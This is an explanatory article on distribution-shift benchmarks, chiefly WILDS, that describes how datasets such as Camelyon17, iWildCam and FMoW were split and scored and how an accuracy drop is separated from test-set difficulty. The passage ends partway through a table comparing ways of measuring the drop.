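# Distribution-Shift Benchmarks: How Model Accuracy Changes on New Domains and Populations

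## What is distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it later processes in testing or deployment. Some shift is nearly unavoidable because training data always come from particular sources, such as a few hospitals or a few hundred wildlife cameras. Shift can substantially reduce a model's accuracy, and conventional tests don't reveal the loss. Distribution-shift benchmarks are public datasets for measuring this loss. Each benchmark specifies the data a model may train on, the different data used to test it, and a scoring rule.

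### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Breast cancer often spreads to the lymph nodes, and pathologists check for it by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. A classifier can do part of this work. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, includes one for this task, called Camelyon17-WILDS. It contains roughly 450,000 small square images, or patches, from 50 digitized slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. For each patch, the model must predict whether the central region contains any tumour.

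Three of the hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the tuning data, and the fifth the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. They trained a standard image-classification network of the period, which correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the three training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from the fifth. Half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%.

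Many of the differences between the hospitals have little to do with cancer. Laboratories stain tissue to make its structures visible, and the staining protocol and the scanner both affect the colours in the image. Koh and colleagues identify staining as the main source of variation in this dataset, though patient populations can differ too.

Those figures date from 2020. Many newer classifiers build on pathology foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad collections of slides and then adapt to a particular task. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve of these models with older networks and found that they generalized better across domains, yet still lost accuracy when the test data no longer resembled the training data. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong and colleagues,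 2025) examined ten such models and found that a model's internal representation of an image could be used to predict the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer.

Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*. With a foundation model called UNI, a classifier for telling two kinds of lung cancer apart scored 82.7% at the hospital that supplied its training data and 78.8% at other hospitals. This gap is smaller than the lymph-node one, but the tasks differ, so it doesn't measure progress since 2020. On whole slides of kidney cancer, the same foundation model scored higher at other hospitals (95.1%) than at the training hospital (89.2%), though chance may explain that result because each hospital contributed only 12 to 43 slides. "Distribution shift" refers to a change in the data,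 so its effect on accuracy has to be measured separately.

### What an ordinary test assumes

Developers usually divide a labelled dataset into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to choose among versions of the model that differ in their settings (hyperparameters) or in how long they trained, a step called model selection. They use the test set to report final performance. Insper's *Train/Val/Test Split*, a university course page, says to use the test set only once, because anyone who changes the model after seeing its test score has begun tuning it to the test set.

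Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $P(x,y)$ for the distribution that generates such pairs. A loss $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. Developers want a model $f$ with low risk, the expected loss over the whole of $P$, but all they can compute is the average over the $n$ examples they have:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad \hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

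Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the model $f$ to minimize the average loss on the training data. In this field, "standard training" means ERM, and later sections use it as the baseline for every specialized method.

Estimating the risk from the test average requires assuming that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example in training, testing and later use is drawn independently from the same distribution $P$. When this holds, test sets work very well. If a model gets 90% of 10,000 test examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/10{,}000}$, or 0.3 percentage points. But if the model is used on data from a different distribution $Q$, the quantity of interest is $R_Q(f)$, and a bigger test set from $P$ only gives a more precise estimate of the risk under $P$. Performance on data from the training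 distribution is called in-distribution (ID) performance, and performance on data from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD) performance.

The assumption that examples are independent is also doubtful. The 302,436 training patches in Camelyon17-WILDS come from only 30 slides, and patches from the same slide tend to look alike, so the number of patches overstates the variety in the training data.

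### Domains and mixtures

A domain is a labelled source of data, such as one hospital, camera, country or user. The people who build a dataset decide what counts as one; they could have split the tumour patches by scanner or by patient. Koh and colleagues give each domain $d$ its own fixed distribution $P_d$ and treat the training and test data as two mixtures of the same ingredients:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}}\,P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}}\,P_d.$$

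The weights $q_d$ in each mixture add up to 1, and the training and test distributions differ only in these weights. If the three training hospitals contributed equally, the training weights over the five hospitals would be $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0)$ and the test weights $(0,0,0,0,1)$.

No hospital there has a positive weight in both lists. This is the defining feature of domain generalization, the task of performing well on domains absent from the training data. Domain adaptation is a related, slightly easier task in which, as Vardi and colleagues explain, developers can use unlabelled data from the target hospital during training.

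In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in the training data and only the proportions change. For example, WILDS includes a dataset of online comments in which the model has to detect toxicity and the domains are the demographic groups that comments mention, some of them scarce in training. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each domain, weighted by the domain's share of the data. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on a group that makes up 90% of the data, and 60% of the time on the remaining group. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but this would fall to 77.5% if the groups were equal in size, and to 60% if the data contained only the smaller group. No mix of the two groups can bring accuracy below 60%, so researchers usually judge subpopulation shift by accuracy on the worst-served group. This arithmetic gives no lower limit for domain generalization,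 where a model could do well at each of three hospitals and still do badly at a fourth.

Some problems combine domain generalization and subpopulation shift. In one WILDS dataset, the model must identify land use from satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. This is domain generalization over time because the training and test years don't overlap. It is also subpopulation shift over regions, since the same world regions appear in both periods but are very unequally represented. As Koh and colleagues acknowledge, the two types aren't sharply distinct, because a domain can be so rare in the training data that it is effectively missing.

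### Covariate, label and concept shift

An older vocabulary sorts shifts by the part of the distribution that changes. Any joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y),$$

and each kind of shift changes one factor while its partner stays put. The figures in the examples are invented for illustration.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
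|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the inputs | $P(y\mid x)$ | Dark-stained patches go from 10% to 60% of the data, and 30% of dark patches contain tumour before and after |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, the labels | $P(x\mid y)$ | Pneumonia goes from 0.1% to 5% of patients, and the X-rays of people who have it look the same as before |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$, the labels given the inputs | $P(x)$ | Two teams label the same 1,000 comments, and one team marks 300 as toxic, the other 450 |

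Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse because both change the distribution of inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a cough to distinguish them. Suppose that 90% of people with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of people without it. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has about a 0.9% chance of having it. If 5% of patients have it, that chance rises to about 32%. This is label shift because the rates of coughing in people with and without pneumonia stay the same, but the correct prediction for a coughing patient changes greatly. A method that assumed covariate shift would still predict 0.9%.

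Knowing which kind of shift is present can be very useful. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model whose training data contained 0.1% pneumonia cases and which, one January, starts to flag 5% of patients. The model is fixed, so the patients must have changed, but the true rate of pneumonia may not be 5%. Under label shift, the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same as on the old data. If those are 80% and 0.02% (again invented numbers, which reproduce the original 0.1%), the true rate $\pi$ satisfies $0.8\pi+0.0002(1-\pi)=0.05$. That gives about 6.2%, without diagnosing any new patients. Lipton and colleagues' estimator extends this calculation to any number of classes by replacing the two rates with the model's confusion matrix from the old data.

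Concept shift is much harder to handle. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of words such as "queer", which some people use as an insult and others have reclaimed, so the same sentence can be toxic or harmless depending on who wrote it. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme case in which everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog" overnight. The photographs stay the same but every label is now wrong, and no algorithm could discover this from the photographs. Learning a robust classifier is therefore impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. Koh and colleagues deal with this by testing on domains that resemble the training domains. They also supply training data from several domains and mark the source of each example, so that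 a method has a chance to learn what varies between domains and what doesn't.

Domains describe where the data came from, while the terms covariate, label and concept shift describe which probabilities changed. Lecture notes on *distribution shift* from the University of Pennsylvania treat changes over time, environment or group as largely separate from these three types. A new hospital could bring all three at once, with different stains (covariate), sicker patients (label) and pathologists who use different diagnostic criteria (concept). Benchmark builders sometimes remove one type. Koh and colleagues balanced every split of the tumour data to half tumour and half normal tissue, so a change in how common tumours are does not contribute to the drop to 70.3%. In their wildlife-camera dataset, they let the animals' frequencies vary from camera to camera, as they do in the field.

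### How researchers score the results

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is the default. It misleads when some classes are rare. About a third of the images in the wildlife-camera dataset contain no animal at all, and the endangered species that ecologists care about most hardly ever appear. Koh and colleagues therefore score that dataset by macro F1. For a single class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, recall is the share of the class's true examples that it finds, and

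$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of this score over all classes, so a rare species like the ocelot counts as much as a common one like the turkey. If 90 of 100 photos are empty and 10 show an ocelot, a model that always predicts "empty" has an accuracy of 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 on the empty class and 0 on ocelots, for a macro F1 of 0.47. The average covers only the classes present in a given test set, so scores from two sets with different rare species are not quite comparable.

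Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. It works well when there are a few large groups. With thousands of small groups, the lowest accuracy would mostly reflect chance, so percentile accuracy is more stable. For a WILDS dataset of product reviews, Koh and colleagues compute accuracy separately for each reviewer and report the 10th percentile, which roughly nine in ten reviewers reach or exceed.

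The accuracy drop is ID performance minus OOD performance, in the dataset's metric. A 16-point drop in macro F1 is a different quantity from a 16-point drop in accuracy, so it makes little sense to rank datasets by their drops.

### From artificial shifts to natural ones

Researchers studied distribution shift long before WILDS, but the early datasets tended to be small by modern standards, and much of the later work relied on shifts that researchers created themselves. ImageNet-C adds noise and blur to photographs from ImageNet, a large standard dataset. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits. PACS trains models on cartoons and other stylized pictures and tests them on photographs.

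With an artificial shift, the experimenter knows exactly what changed, and the results sometimes carry over to real shifts. Koh and colleagues cite work in which adding artificial blur to the training images improved performance on naturally blurry photographs. But they also cite models that were robust to image corruptions but did poorly on a new dataset of ordinary photographs, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. A good score on an artificial shift is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well on data from a new hospital or camera trap.

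A benchmark made of real photographs can still test an unrealistic shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime pictures and tested only on night-time ones. Any team seriously building such a detector would have collected pictures at night too. Koh and colleagues wanted a train-test split that could plausibly arise in use. In such a split, many things usually change at once, which makes it harder to tell which of them lowered the model's accuracy.

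## How is a benchmark of real-world shifts assembled?

Building a benchmark of real-world shifts mostly means taking data that other people collected and dividing it differently. All ten WILDS datasets come from earlier ones, and some of the originals had splits that hid the shift. The organizers of the Camelyon17 tumour challenge put slides from all five hospitals in both the training set and the test set. The creators of Py150, a collection of Python code, split its files without regard to which project each file came from. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues redrew these splits so that the test data come from hospitals and projects missing from the training data.

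### What a dataset needed to get into WILDS

Koh and colleagues chose the datasets with specialists from each field, using three criteria:

- The shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of a standard model.
- The split and the metric had to reflect a real use of the model.
- The training data had to offer "leverage", meaning something from which a model could learn to cope with the shift. In practice this meant several training domains, with the source of every example marked.

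Without training data from several domains to learn from, every method might fail on a benchmark, which would make it useless for comparing them. The number of training domains varies widely between datasets. The wildlife dataset has 243 training cameras, while the tumour dataset has three training hospitals.

Relevance took more judgement. For ecologists, the more realistic task would be to count the distinct animals of each species across a whole collection of photos, but Koh and colleagues settled for naming the species in each photo, which is simpler and still useful. For code completion, they changed the metric to count only the names of classes and methods, because programmers mostly use autocomplete for those. Accuracy over all the code would mostly reflect things like punctuation, which models rarely get wrong.

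The type of shift also depended on the application. Conservationists install new cameras and shops gain new customers, so a model in those settings has to handle domains it has never seen. Toxicity detection became a subpopulation problem because its rare groups appear in the training data.

| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Domains; examples | Metric | Split (training / validation / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
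| iWildCam | Camera-trap photo | Species (182 classes) | Camera | 323; 203,029 | Macro F1 | 243 / 32 / 48 cameras, at random |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue patch | Tumour or not | Hospital | 5; 455,954 | Accuracy | 3 / 1 / 1 hospitals |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment (1,139 classes) | Experimental batch | 51; 125,510 | Accuracy | 33 / 4 / 14 batches |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule, as a graph | Results of 128 lab tests | Scaffold (group of similar molecules) | 120,084; 437,929 | Average precision | Largest / middle / smallest scaffolds |
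| GlobalWheat | Photo of a wheat field from above | Boxes around wheat heads | Imaging session | 47; 6,515 | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions | Europe / Asia and Africa / North America and Australia |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned, by label | 16; 448,000 | Worst-group accuracy | Different articles, at random |
| FMoW | Satellite image | Land use (62 classes) | Year and region | 80; 141,696 | Worst-region accuracy | Before 2013 / 2013–2015 / 2016 onwards |
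| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Index of household wealth | Country, urban or rural | 46; 19,669 | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 13–14 / 4–5 / 4–5 countries, in five rotations |
| Amazon | Product review | Stars (1 to 5) | Reviewer | 3,920; 539,502 | 10th-percentile accuracy | 1,252 / 1,334 / 1,334 reviewers, at random |
| Py150 | Python code | Next token | Code repository | 8,421; 150,000 files | Accuracy on class and method names | Different repositories, mostly at random |

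Average precision measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Two counts in the table differ from those in Koh and colleagues' overview. The overview lists 523,846 satellite images, the size of the original collection, but the parts they use total 141,696. It also lists 2,586 Amazon reviewers, which matches the number of training reviewers plus those in only one of the two held-out groups.

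iWildCam, Amazon and most of Py150 assign domains to training or testing at random, so there is little reason to expect the test domains to be harder. Other datasets are split deliberately. The molecule test set contains only scaffolds with a single known molecule, which makes it as varied as possible, and the wheat test set comes from different continents than the training set. A deliberate split can represent a particular use more faithfully, but the test data may then be harder for reasons unrelated to the shift.

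Koh and colleagues also worked to keep near-copies of training examples out of the test sets. They kept comments on the same article in the same split and removed reviews with identical text. Their code-completion model had already been trained on another public collection, CodeSearchNet, so they assigned every repository in that collection to the training set.

Koh and colleagues were less strict with PovertyMap. Test images from familiar countries can show some of the same ground as training images, because they sampled uniformly at random, whereas the creators of the original dataset had kept the areas apart. A model can therefore gain some ID accuracy by memorizing places. Koh and colleagues argue that memorizing becomes a sensible strategy as more of the ground is labelled. They also report a much larger drop than the original creators did, which they attribute to the differences in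 splitting.

### iWildCam, from raw photos to final split

The photos in iWildCam come from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The Wildlife Conservation Society supplied the photos through a public competition in 2020. The organizers were keeping the test set secret for later use, so Koh and colleagues could use only the training set. Following the organizers' changes for 2021, they removed photos taken indoors or with people in the background, along with a class called "unknown".

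They then drew 32 cameras at random for OOD validation and 48 for OOD testing. They divided the photos from the other 243 cameras by date into a training set, an ID validation set and an ID test set, so the ID validation and test sets show the same places as the training set on different days. Cameras with too few dates to appear in all three sets went entirely into training. A passing animal sets off a burst of nearly identical photos, so they kept each burst within a single set. Finally, they deleted test photos of any species that was missing from the training set.

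| Part | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 photos, 243 cameras | 76,863 images, before 2013 |
| ID validation | 7,314 photos, same cameras, other days | 11,483 images, before 2013, other places |
| ID test | 8,154 photos, same cameras, other days | 11,327 images, before 2013, other places |
| OOD validation | 14,961 photos, 32 new cameras | 19,915 images, 2013–2015, other places |
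| OOD test | 42,791 photos, 48 new cameras | 22,108 images, 2016 onwards, other places |

Splitting cameras at random can produce dissimilar groups, because some cameras took a single photo and one took 8,494. The validation cameras happened to have a smaller share of empty frames. A standard model was more accurate on the test cameras (71.6%) than on the validation cameras (62.7%), but its macro F1 was lower on the test cameras (31.0 against 37.4). Empty frames count for much less in macro F1, and the mix of rare species also differs between the two groups.

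Noise in the labels limits how high any score can go. Some ecologists label a whole burst of photos with the animal's name, including frames taken after it has left, while others label each frame separately. This noise affects familiar and new cameras equally.

Koh and colleagues also left out MegaDetector, a model that finds the animal in a picture, although it was known to help. The best entrants in the competition ran it first and then classified only the region it found. MegaDetector's training data aren't public, which would have made controlled experiments difficult. Without it, the WILDS baseline is weaker than what a conservation group could have built in 2020.

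### FMoW, from raw images to final split

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is a collection of over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018. Each image is labeled with the purpose of the building or land it shows, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. FMoW's creators intended a model to look at a series of images of one place. Koh and colleagues simplified this by treating each image separately, and they shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels, though the originals can be thousands of pixels wide.

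The original creators had already put different places in their training, validation and test portions. Koh and colleagues kept that division and also split the images by date. From the training portion, they used only images from before 2013. In the validation portion, images from before 2013 became the ID validation set and those from 2013 to 2015 became the OOD validation set. In the test portion, images from before 2013 became the ID test set and those from 2016 on became the OOD test set. They left out all other images.

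As a result, both test sets show places absent from the training data, but only the OOD test set shows a later period, so comparing them measures the effect of time. Splitting by date alone would have put earlier pictures of the test sites in the training data.

The metric is the model's accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst (Africa and Oceania have the fewest images). A large gap between regions appeared only in the later images, so a test of regional fairness on images from the training period would have missed it.

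When a benchmark splits its data by time, the training and test sets also differ in whatever else changed over that time. A new satellite, WorldView-3, began to supply images in 2014, so some test images come from a sensor that didn't exist in the training period. Koh and colleagues looked for a sudden fall in accuracy when the satellite arrived but found a gradual decline, which suggests that the new sensor wasn't the main cause.

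### Why there are two kinds of validation set

Photos from familiar cameras are an imperfect basis for choosing a model meant for new cameras, since the version that does best on them may have learned their backgrounds. Koh and colleagues therefore supply an out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set, with a shift similar to the test set's but different domains, and use it for all model selection. Researchers need the in-distribution (ID) sets to tell whether a method with higher OOD accuracy is less affected by the shift or simply better at the task everywhere.

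Selecting models on the OOD validation set had a modest benefit. Koh and colleagues tuned their standard models on six datasets, once with the OOD validation set and once with the ID validation set. On the tumour data, using the OOD set instead of the ID set raised accuracy at the test hospital from 65.8% to 70.3% but lowered it at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%. It raised macro F1 by 1.2 points on iWildCam and accuracy by 0.9 points on FMoW, with no gain on the other three datasets. Koh and colleagues also cite the opposite finding from DomainBed, an earlier collection of image datasets, where ID validation led to better models. They suggest that DomainBed's domains (cartoons and photographs, for example) may be too few and too different for one to be a good guide to another.

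Accuracy at a single validation hospital can also be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. The tumour models averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital, far higher than at the test hospital. Across training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, test scores also varied about twice as much as validation scores. Some runs did well at both hospitals, but validation accuracy couldn't reliably identify them. Koh and colleagues therefore asked for ten runs on this dataset, compared with three for most others. The WILDS package page still advises against using this dataset alone to develop a method.

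Some datasets lack one of the sets. The tumour data have no in-distribution (ID) test set, because in practice nobody would have labels for only a random sample of patches from a slide. CivilComments has no separate ID validation set, because its ordinary validation set already has the same distribution as the training data.

### The candidates that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues also describe the datasets they tried and rejected, which makes it possible to see how the criteria worked.

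Koh and colleagues rejected several candidate datasets because model performance did not drop enough under shift. One was BDD100K, a large set of driving images, where the task was to list the kinds of object in each image. They found no substantial drop between users, locations, times or types of weather. Other researchers had reported drops on the same images for harder tasks, such as drawing a box around each object. Koh and colleagues speculate that harder tasks suffer more from shift, in which case BDD100K was rejected as much because of the task as because of the data.

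WILDS also tested splitting the Amazon reviews by product category and by date, and Yelp reviews by user and by date. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops in performance. The benchmark includes the Amazon data split by reviewer, a shift that models handled badly.

Koh and colleagues rejected ENCODE even though it had a performance gap. Regulatory proteins attach to DNA and switch genes on or off, and the task was to predict where a given protein attaches in a new type of cell. This is difficult because the same stretch of DNA can bind the protein in one cell type and not in another. They studied two proteins, using 14 maps of binding sites, and couldn't train a model that worked on all the cell types, even when the training data included every one of them. That suggested that the model or its inputs were inadequate, in which case no training method could be expected to close the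 gap. The task's difficulty also varied greatly with the choice of test cells. They also rejected a dataset of police stops in New York because its large differences between groups did not come from distribution shift.

WILDS leaves out some fields entirely for more practical reasons. Privacy rules keep most health records and student data out of public benchmarks. Researchers had shown that commercial speech recognition makes more errors for Black speakers, but the training data for those systems is not public. Some medical shifts come from an abrupt change in procedure, and past data may not contain anything that would teach a model to handle the change. WILDS also excludes feedback loops, in which a model affects the data it later receives, as a recommendation system does.

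### Why the average drop in WILDS is not the typical drop

Koh and colleagues selected the shifts in WILDS because models failed on them, so the accuracy drops on WILDS can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose in a typical deployment.

A benchmark's average accuracy drop could be much larger than the average across all deployments. Suppose 100 models are deployed in new settings, where 70 lose 2 points of accuracy and 30 lose 15. The average loss is 5.9 points, but a benchmark that includes only drops of more than 10 points would show an average of 15, even if every measurement were perfect. Nobody knows the real proportions, because nobody has drawn a random sample of deployments. The rejected datasets show only that shifts with small drops exist and weren't hard to find.

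Selection can also happen within a dataset. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose a distinctive hospital as the test hospital for the tumour data. If they had swapped it with the validation hospital, the accuracy drop would probably have been much smaller.

The leverage criterion may bias the benchmark in the opposite direction. It excludes shifts that no model could learn to handle from the available data, and some of those could be worse than any in WILDS. But there is no way to calculate how much this offsets the first bias.

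WILDS is still useful for comparing training methods. Koh and colleagues had good reason to look for failures, because a dataset on which standard training loses no accuracy can't be used to test whether another method is more robust. Their results also establish that large drops in accuracy occur in realistic settings. But a hospital that wants to know how much accuracy a model will lose there has to test it on its own patients.

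### WILDS in 2026

Sagawa (2020), in *WILDS v1.0 Release*, announced the first version of WILDS, with seven datasets, on 14 December 2020. Version 1.1 added the Py150 dataset and changed some existing datasets and default models to shorten training. The WILDS team warned that some of the changes would disrupt running experiments, so scores from the first version cannot safely be compared with later ones. Version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight datasets and, according to the team, did not change the labelled data or the metrics.

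The current release of WILDS is 2.0.1. CodaLab, which used to host the data, has closed, and the WILDS *Dataset downloads* page now links to copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These copies have the same contents and splits. The OGB-MolPCBA data remain with their original host. The Hugging Face collection also includes BDD100K, ENCODE and the police stops data, which were not selected for the original benchmark, so anyone can test a new model on those shifts too.

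The public leaderboard is "no longer actively maintained", according to the WILDS package page. The main leaderboard was meant for methods that used the default models and no outside data, and a separate one tracked larger models and extra pretraining. Newer results have to come from individual papers and are harder to compare, because a higher score may reflect a better training method or just a bigger model.

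### Other ways to build a shift

Researchers can also repeat a dataset's original collection procedure and use the new data only for testing. ImageNetV2 is a test set built this way for ImageNet. Researchers commit to the procedure before they know how models will perform, so they largely avoid choosing a shift because it lowers accuracy. But they have little control over how the new data differs from the old, and may struggle to identify the differences afterwards. They also have to pay for new labels.

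Joining existing datasets takes less work than collecting new data. A model might be trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers photographed from the street, or trained on clip art and tested on sketches. Koh and colleagues regard many of these shifts as more drastic than those a model would encounter in use. Other researchers control the conditions of data collection more closely. The photographs in ObjectNet show objects from a few prescribed viewpoints, which makes it possible to study the effect of camera angle, though people don't normally photograph things that way.

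Another option is to re-split a single collection along a chosen axis. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, turned this into a general recipe for trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where road users will move next. Their recipe has two parts. A characterization function $c$ turns each driving scene $s$ into a description, such as a number, and a splitting function $f$ uses that description to decide whether the scene is available for training:

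$$c:\mathcal{S}\to\mathcal{E},\qquad f:\mathcal{E}\to\{\text{seen},\text{unseen}\}.$$

The WILDS splits fit the same form. For FMoW, $c$ would return the year of an image and $f$ would compare it with 2013 and 2016. For iWildCam, $c$ would return the camera and $f$ would be a random draw. WILDS divides data using facts recorded at collection, while Navarro and colleagues compute a property of each scene and usually hold out scenes at one extreme.

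They applied three versions to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic:

- BackgroundAgents counts the road users that don't affect the self-driving car, according to human annotators. It holds out the 15% of scenes with the most of them and deletes them from those scenes. A good model's prediction for the car shouldn't change.
- EgoSafeShift scores how much danger the car has to anticipate and holds out the top 15%.
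- Environments turns each road map into a network, groups similar networks and holds out the groups that stand apart most clearly. These turned out to be mostly long, straight roads.

As a control, Navarro and colleagues also split the scenes at random. They trained five models on each version, including a simple baseline that had no map or information about other road users. Each model predicts six possible paths for a road user, and the main error measure is the distance between the true end point and the closest predicted end point.

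| Split | Change in end-point error, unseen against seen | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −5.4% |

These are averages over the five models. The random split caused almost no change, so the larger changes come from the way the scenes were divided. Whether a shift did harm depends partly on the metric. In BackgroundAgents, the end-point error rose, but predicted paths came close to other road users less often, possibly because the deletions left fewer of them in the scene.

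Re-splitting needs no new data and keeps the sensors and format the same, and a researcher can add an axis by writing another pair of functions. The held-out sets are also quite distinct, with only 1% overlap between BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift.

It is less realistic, though, because a company that had recorded thousands of dangerous scenes would train on them. EgoSafeShift is therefore at best a stand-in for situations even rarer than those in the collection. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per split, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

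A more basic problem is that the held-out scenes may be easier or harder than the rest. On the straight roads of Environments, the end-point error of the simple baseline fell by 4.6%, while the errors of the other four models rose. Dangerous junctions could be hard to predict even for a model that had trained on plenty of them. The random split can't be used to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, because its test scenes are different. That would require a second model, trained on scenes similar to the held-out ones and tested on the same held-out scenes.

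## How is an accuracy drop measured and traced to the shift?

The simplest measure of an accuracy drop is a model's ID accuracy minus its OOD accuracy. This difference can misstate the effect of the shift because the OOD test set may be harder or easier than the ID one, as with the held-out traffic scenes. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plants, which are harder to tell apart in photographs of densely planted fields. A detector might do worse on those fields even if it had trained only on them.

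Separating the effect of the shift from the effect of difficulty takes a second model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector trained on European photos scores 80% on new European photos and 60% on North American ones. Another detector, trained on photos from both continents, scores 68% on the same North American photos. Write $A(T\to E)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on $T$ and tested on $E$, with $P$ for Europe and $Q$ for North America. Then

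$$\underbrace{A(P\to P)-A(P\to Q)}_{80-60\,=\,20}=\underbrace{A(P\to P)-A(P{+}Q\to Q)}_{80-68\,=\,12\ \text{(difficulty)}}+\underbrace{A(P{+}Q\to Q)-A(P\to Q)}_{68-60\,=\,8\ \text{(shift)}}.$$

Eight of the 20 points come from the shift, because training on North American wheat recovers them. The other 12 remain after that training, so they reflect harder photos. This estimate depends on how good the second model is. If a detector trained only on North American photos scored 71%, the shift would account for 11 points.

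Subtracting accuracy on the new domain from accuracy on the original one can also hide a drop. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews from four product categories. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on clothing reviews, an apparent loss of 0.2 points. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% in that category. Clothing reviews are easier, and the shift had lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. For pet supplies, the same comparison showed that an apparent gain of 1.4 points was a loss of 2.0.

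### Five ways to choose the ID score

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain the in-distribution score that they compare with a model's out-of-distribution score. Only two of these, test-to-test and mixed-to-test, measure both scores on the same test distribution, which controls for how difficult that distribution is.

| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Controls for difficulty? | Labelled data needed from the test domains | WILDS datasets |
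|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | Yes | As much as the normal training set | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | Yes | Enough to train on and still have some left for testing | RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap |
| Train-to-train | Training domains | Training domains | No | None beyond the OOD test set | iWildCam, Camelyon17, Py150 |
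| Average | Training domains | All groups together | No | None beyond the OOD test set | CivilComments, Amazon |
| Random split | Everything, shuffled | Everything, shuffled | No | No large amount | OGB-MolPCBA |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but a fair version needs as much training data from the test domains as from the original ones, and none of the ten datasets has that much. Koh and colleagues used this comparison only on some of the candidate datasets they rejected. Even in those, some product categories had too few reviews for a full-sized training set, which could make a drop look smaller than it was.

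The mixed-to-test comparison is a practical substitute for training a model only on data from the test distribution. Koh and colleagues usually moved part of the test data into the training set and removed an equal number of the original training examples, so that the second model didn't have more training data. Because that model has to fit both distributions, it may do worse than one trained only on the test distribution, and the comparison can understate the effect of the shift. The comparison also shows whether a single model can handle both kinds of data.

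The train-to-train comparison needs only one model, and it works well if the training and test domains are equally hard, which is roughly true of the random splits in iWildCam and Py150. But random assignment makes the groups equal only on average. The two sets of unfamiliar cameras in iWildCam differed by 6.4 points of macro F1, so a drop measured on 48 cameras could be several points too high or too low.

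For subpopulation shift, the average comparison is between a model's accuracy over all the data and its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The gap may arise partly because some groups are harder than others, and partly because accuracy measured on a small group varies by chance. On Yelp reviews, another rejected candidate, a model had an average accuracy of 71.5% but only 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, with 25 test reviews per reviewer. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1%. Chance therefore accounts for 11.4 points of the 15.5-point gap.

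In the molecule dataset, each test scaffold contains only one molecule, which leaves no others from that scaffold to train on. Koh and colleagues instead shuffled all the molecules and split them at random. Many molecules in the shuffled test set still have scaffolds absent from training, so this comparison probably understates the drop.

All the ID scores are also slightly low, because Koh and colleagues reused settings that they had tuned for OOD performance.

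### How much the choice matters

Koh and colleagues report enough results for several datasets to calculate the drop in two ways. ENCODE is the rejected dataset on where proteins attach to DNA. Its row below is for the protein MAX, with liver as the unfamiliar tissue.

| Dataset | Drop by train-to-train | Drop with difficulty controlled | Method of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 25.9 | 13.7 | Mixed-to-test |
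| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 11.9 | Mixed-to-test |
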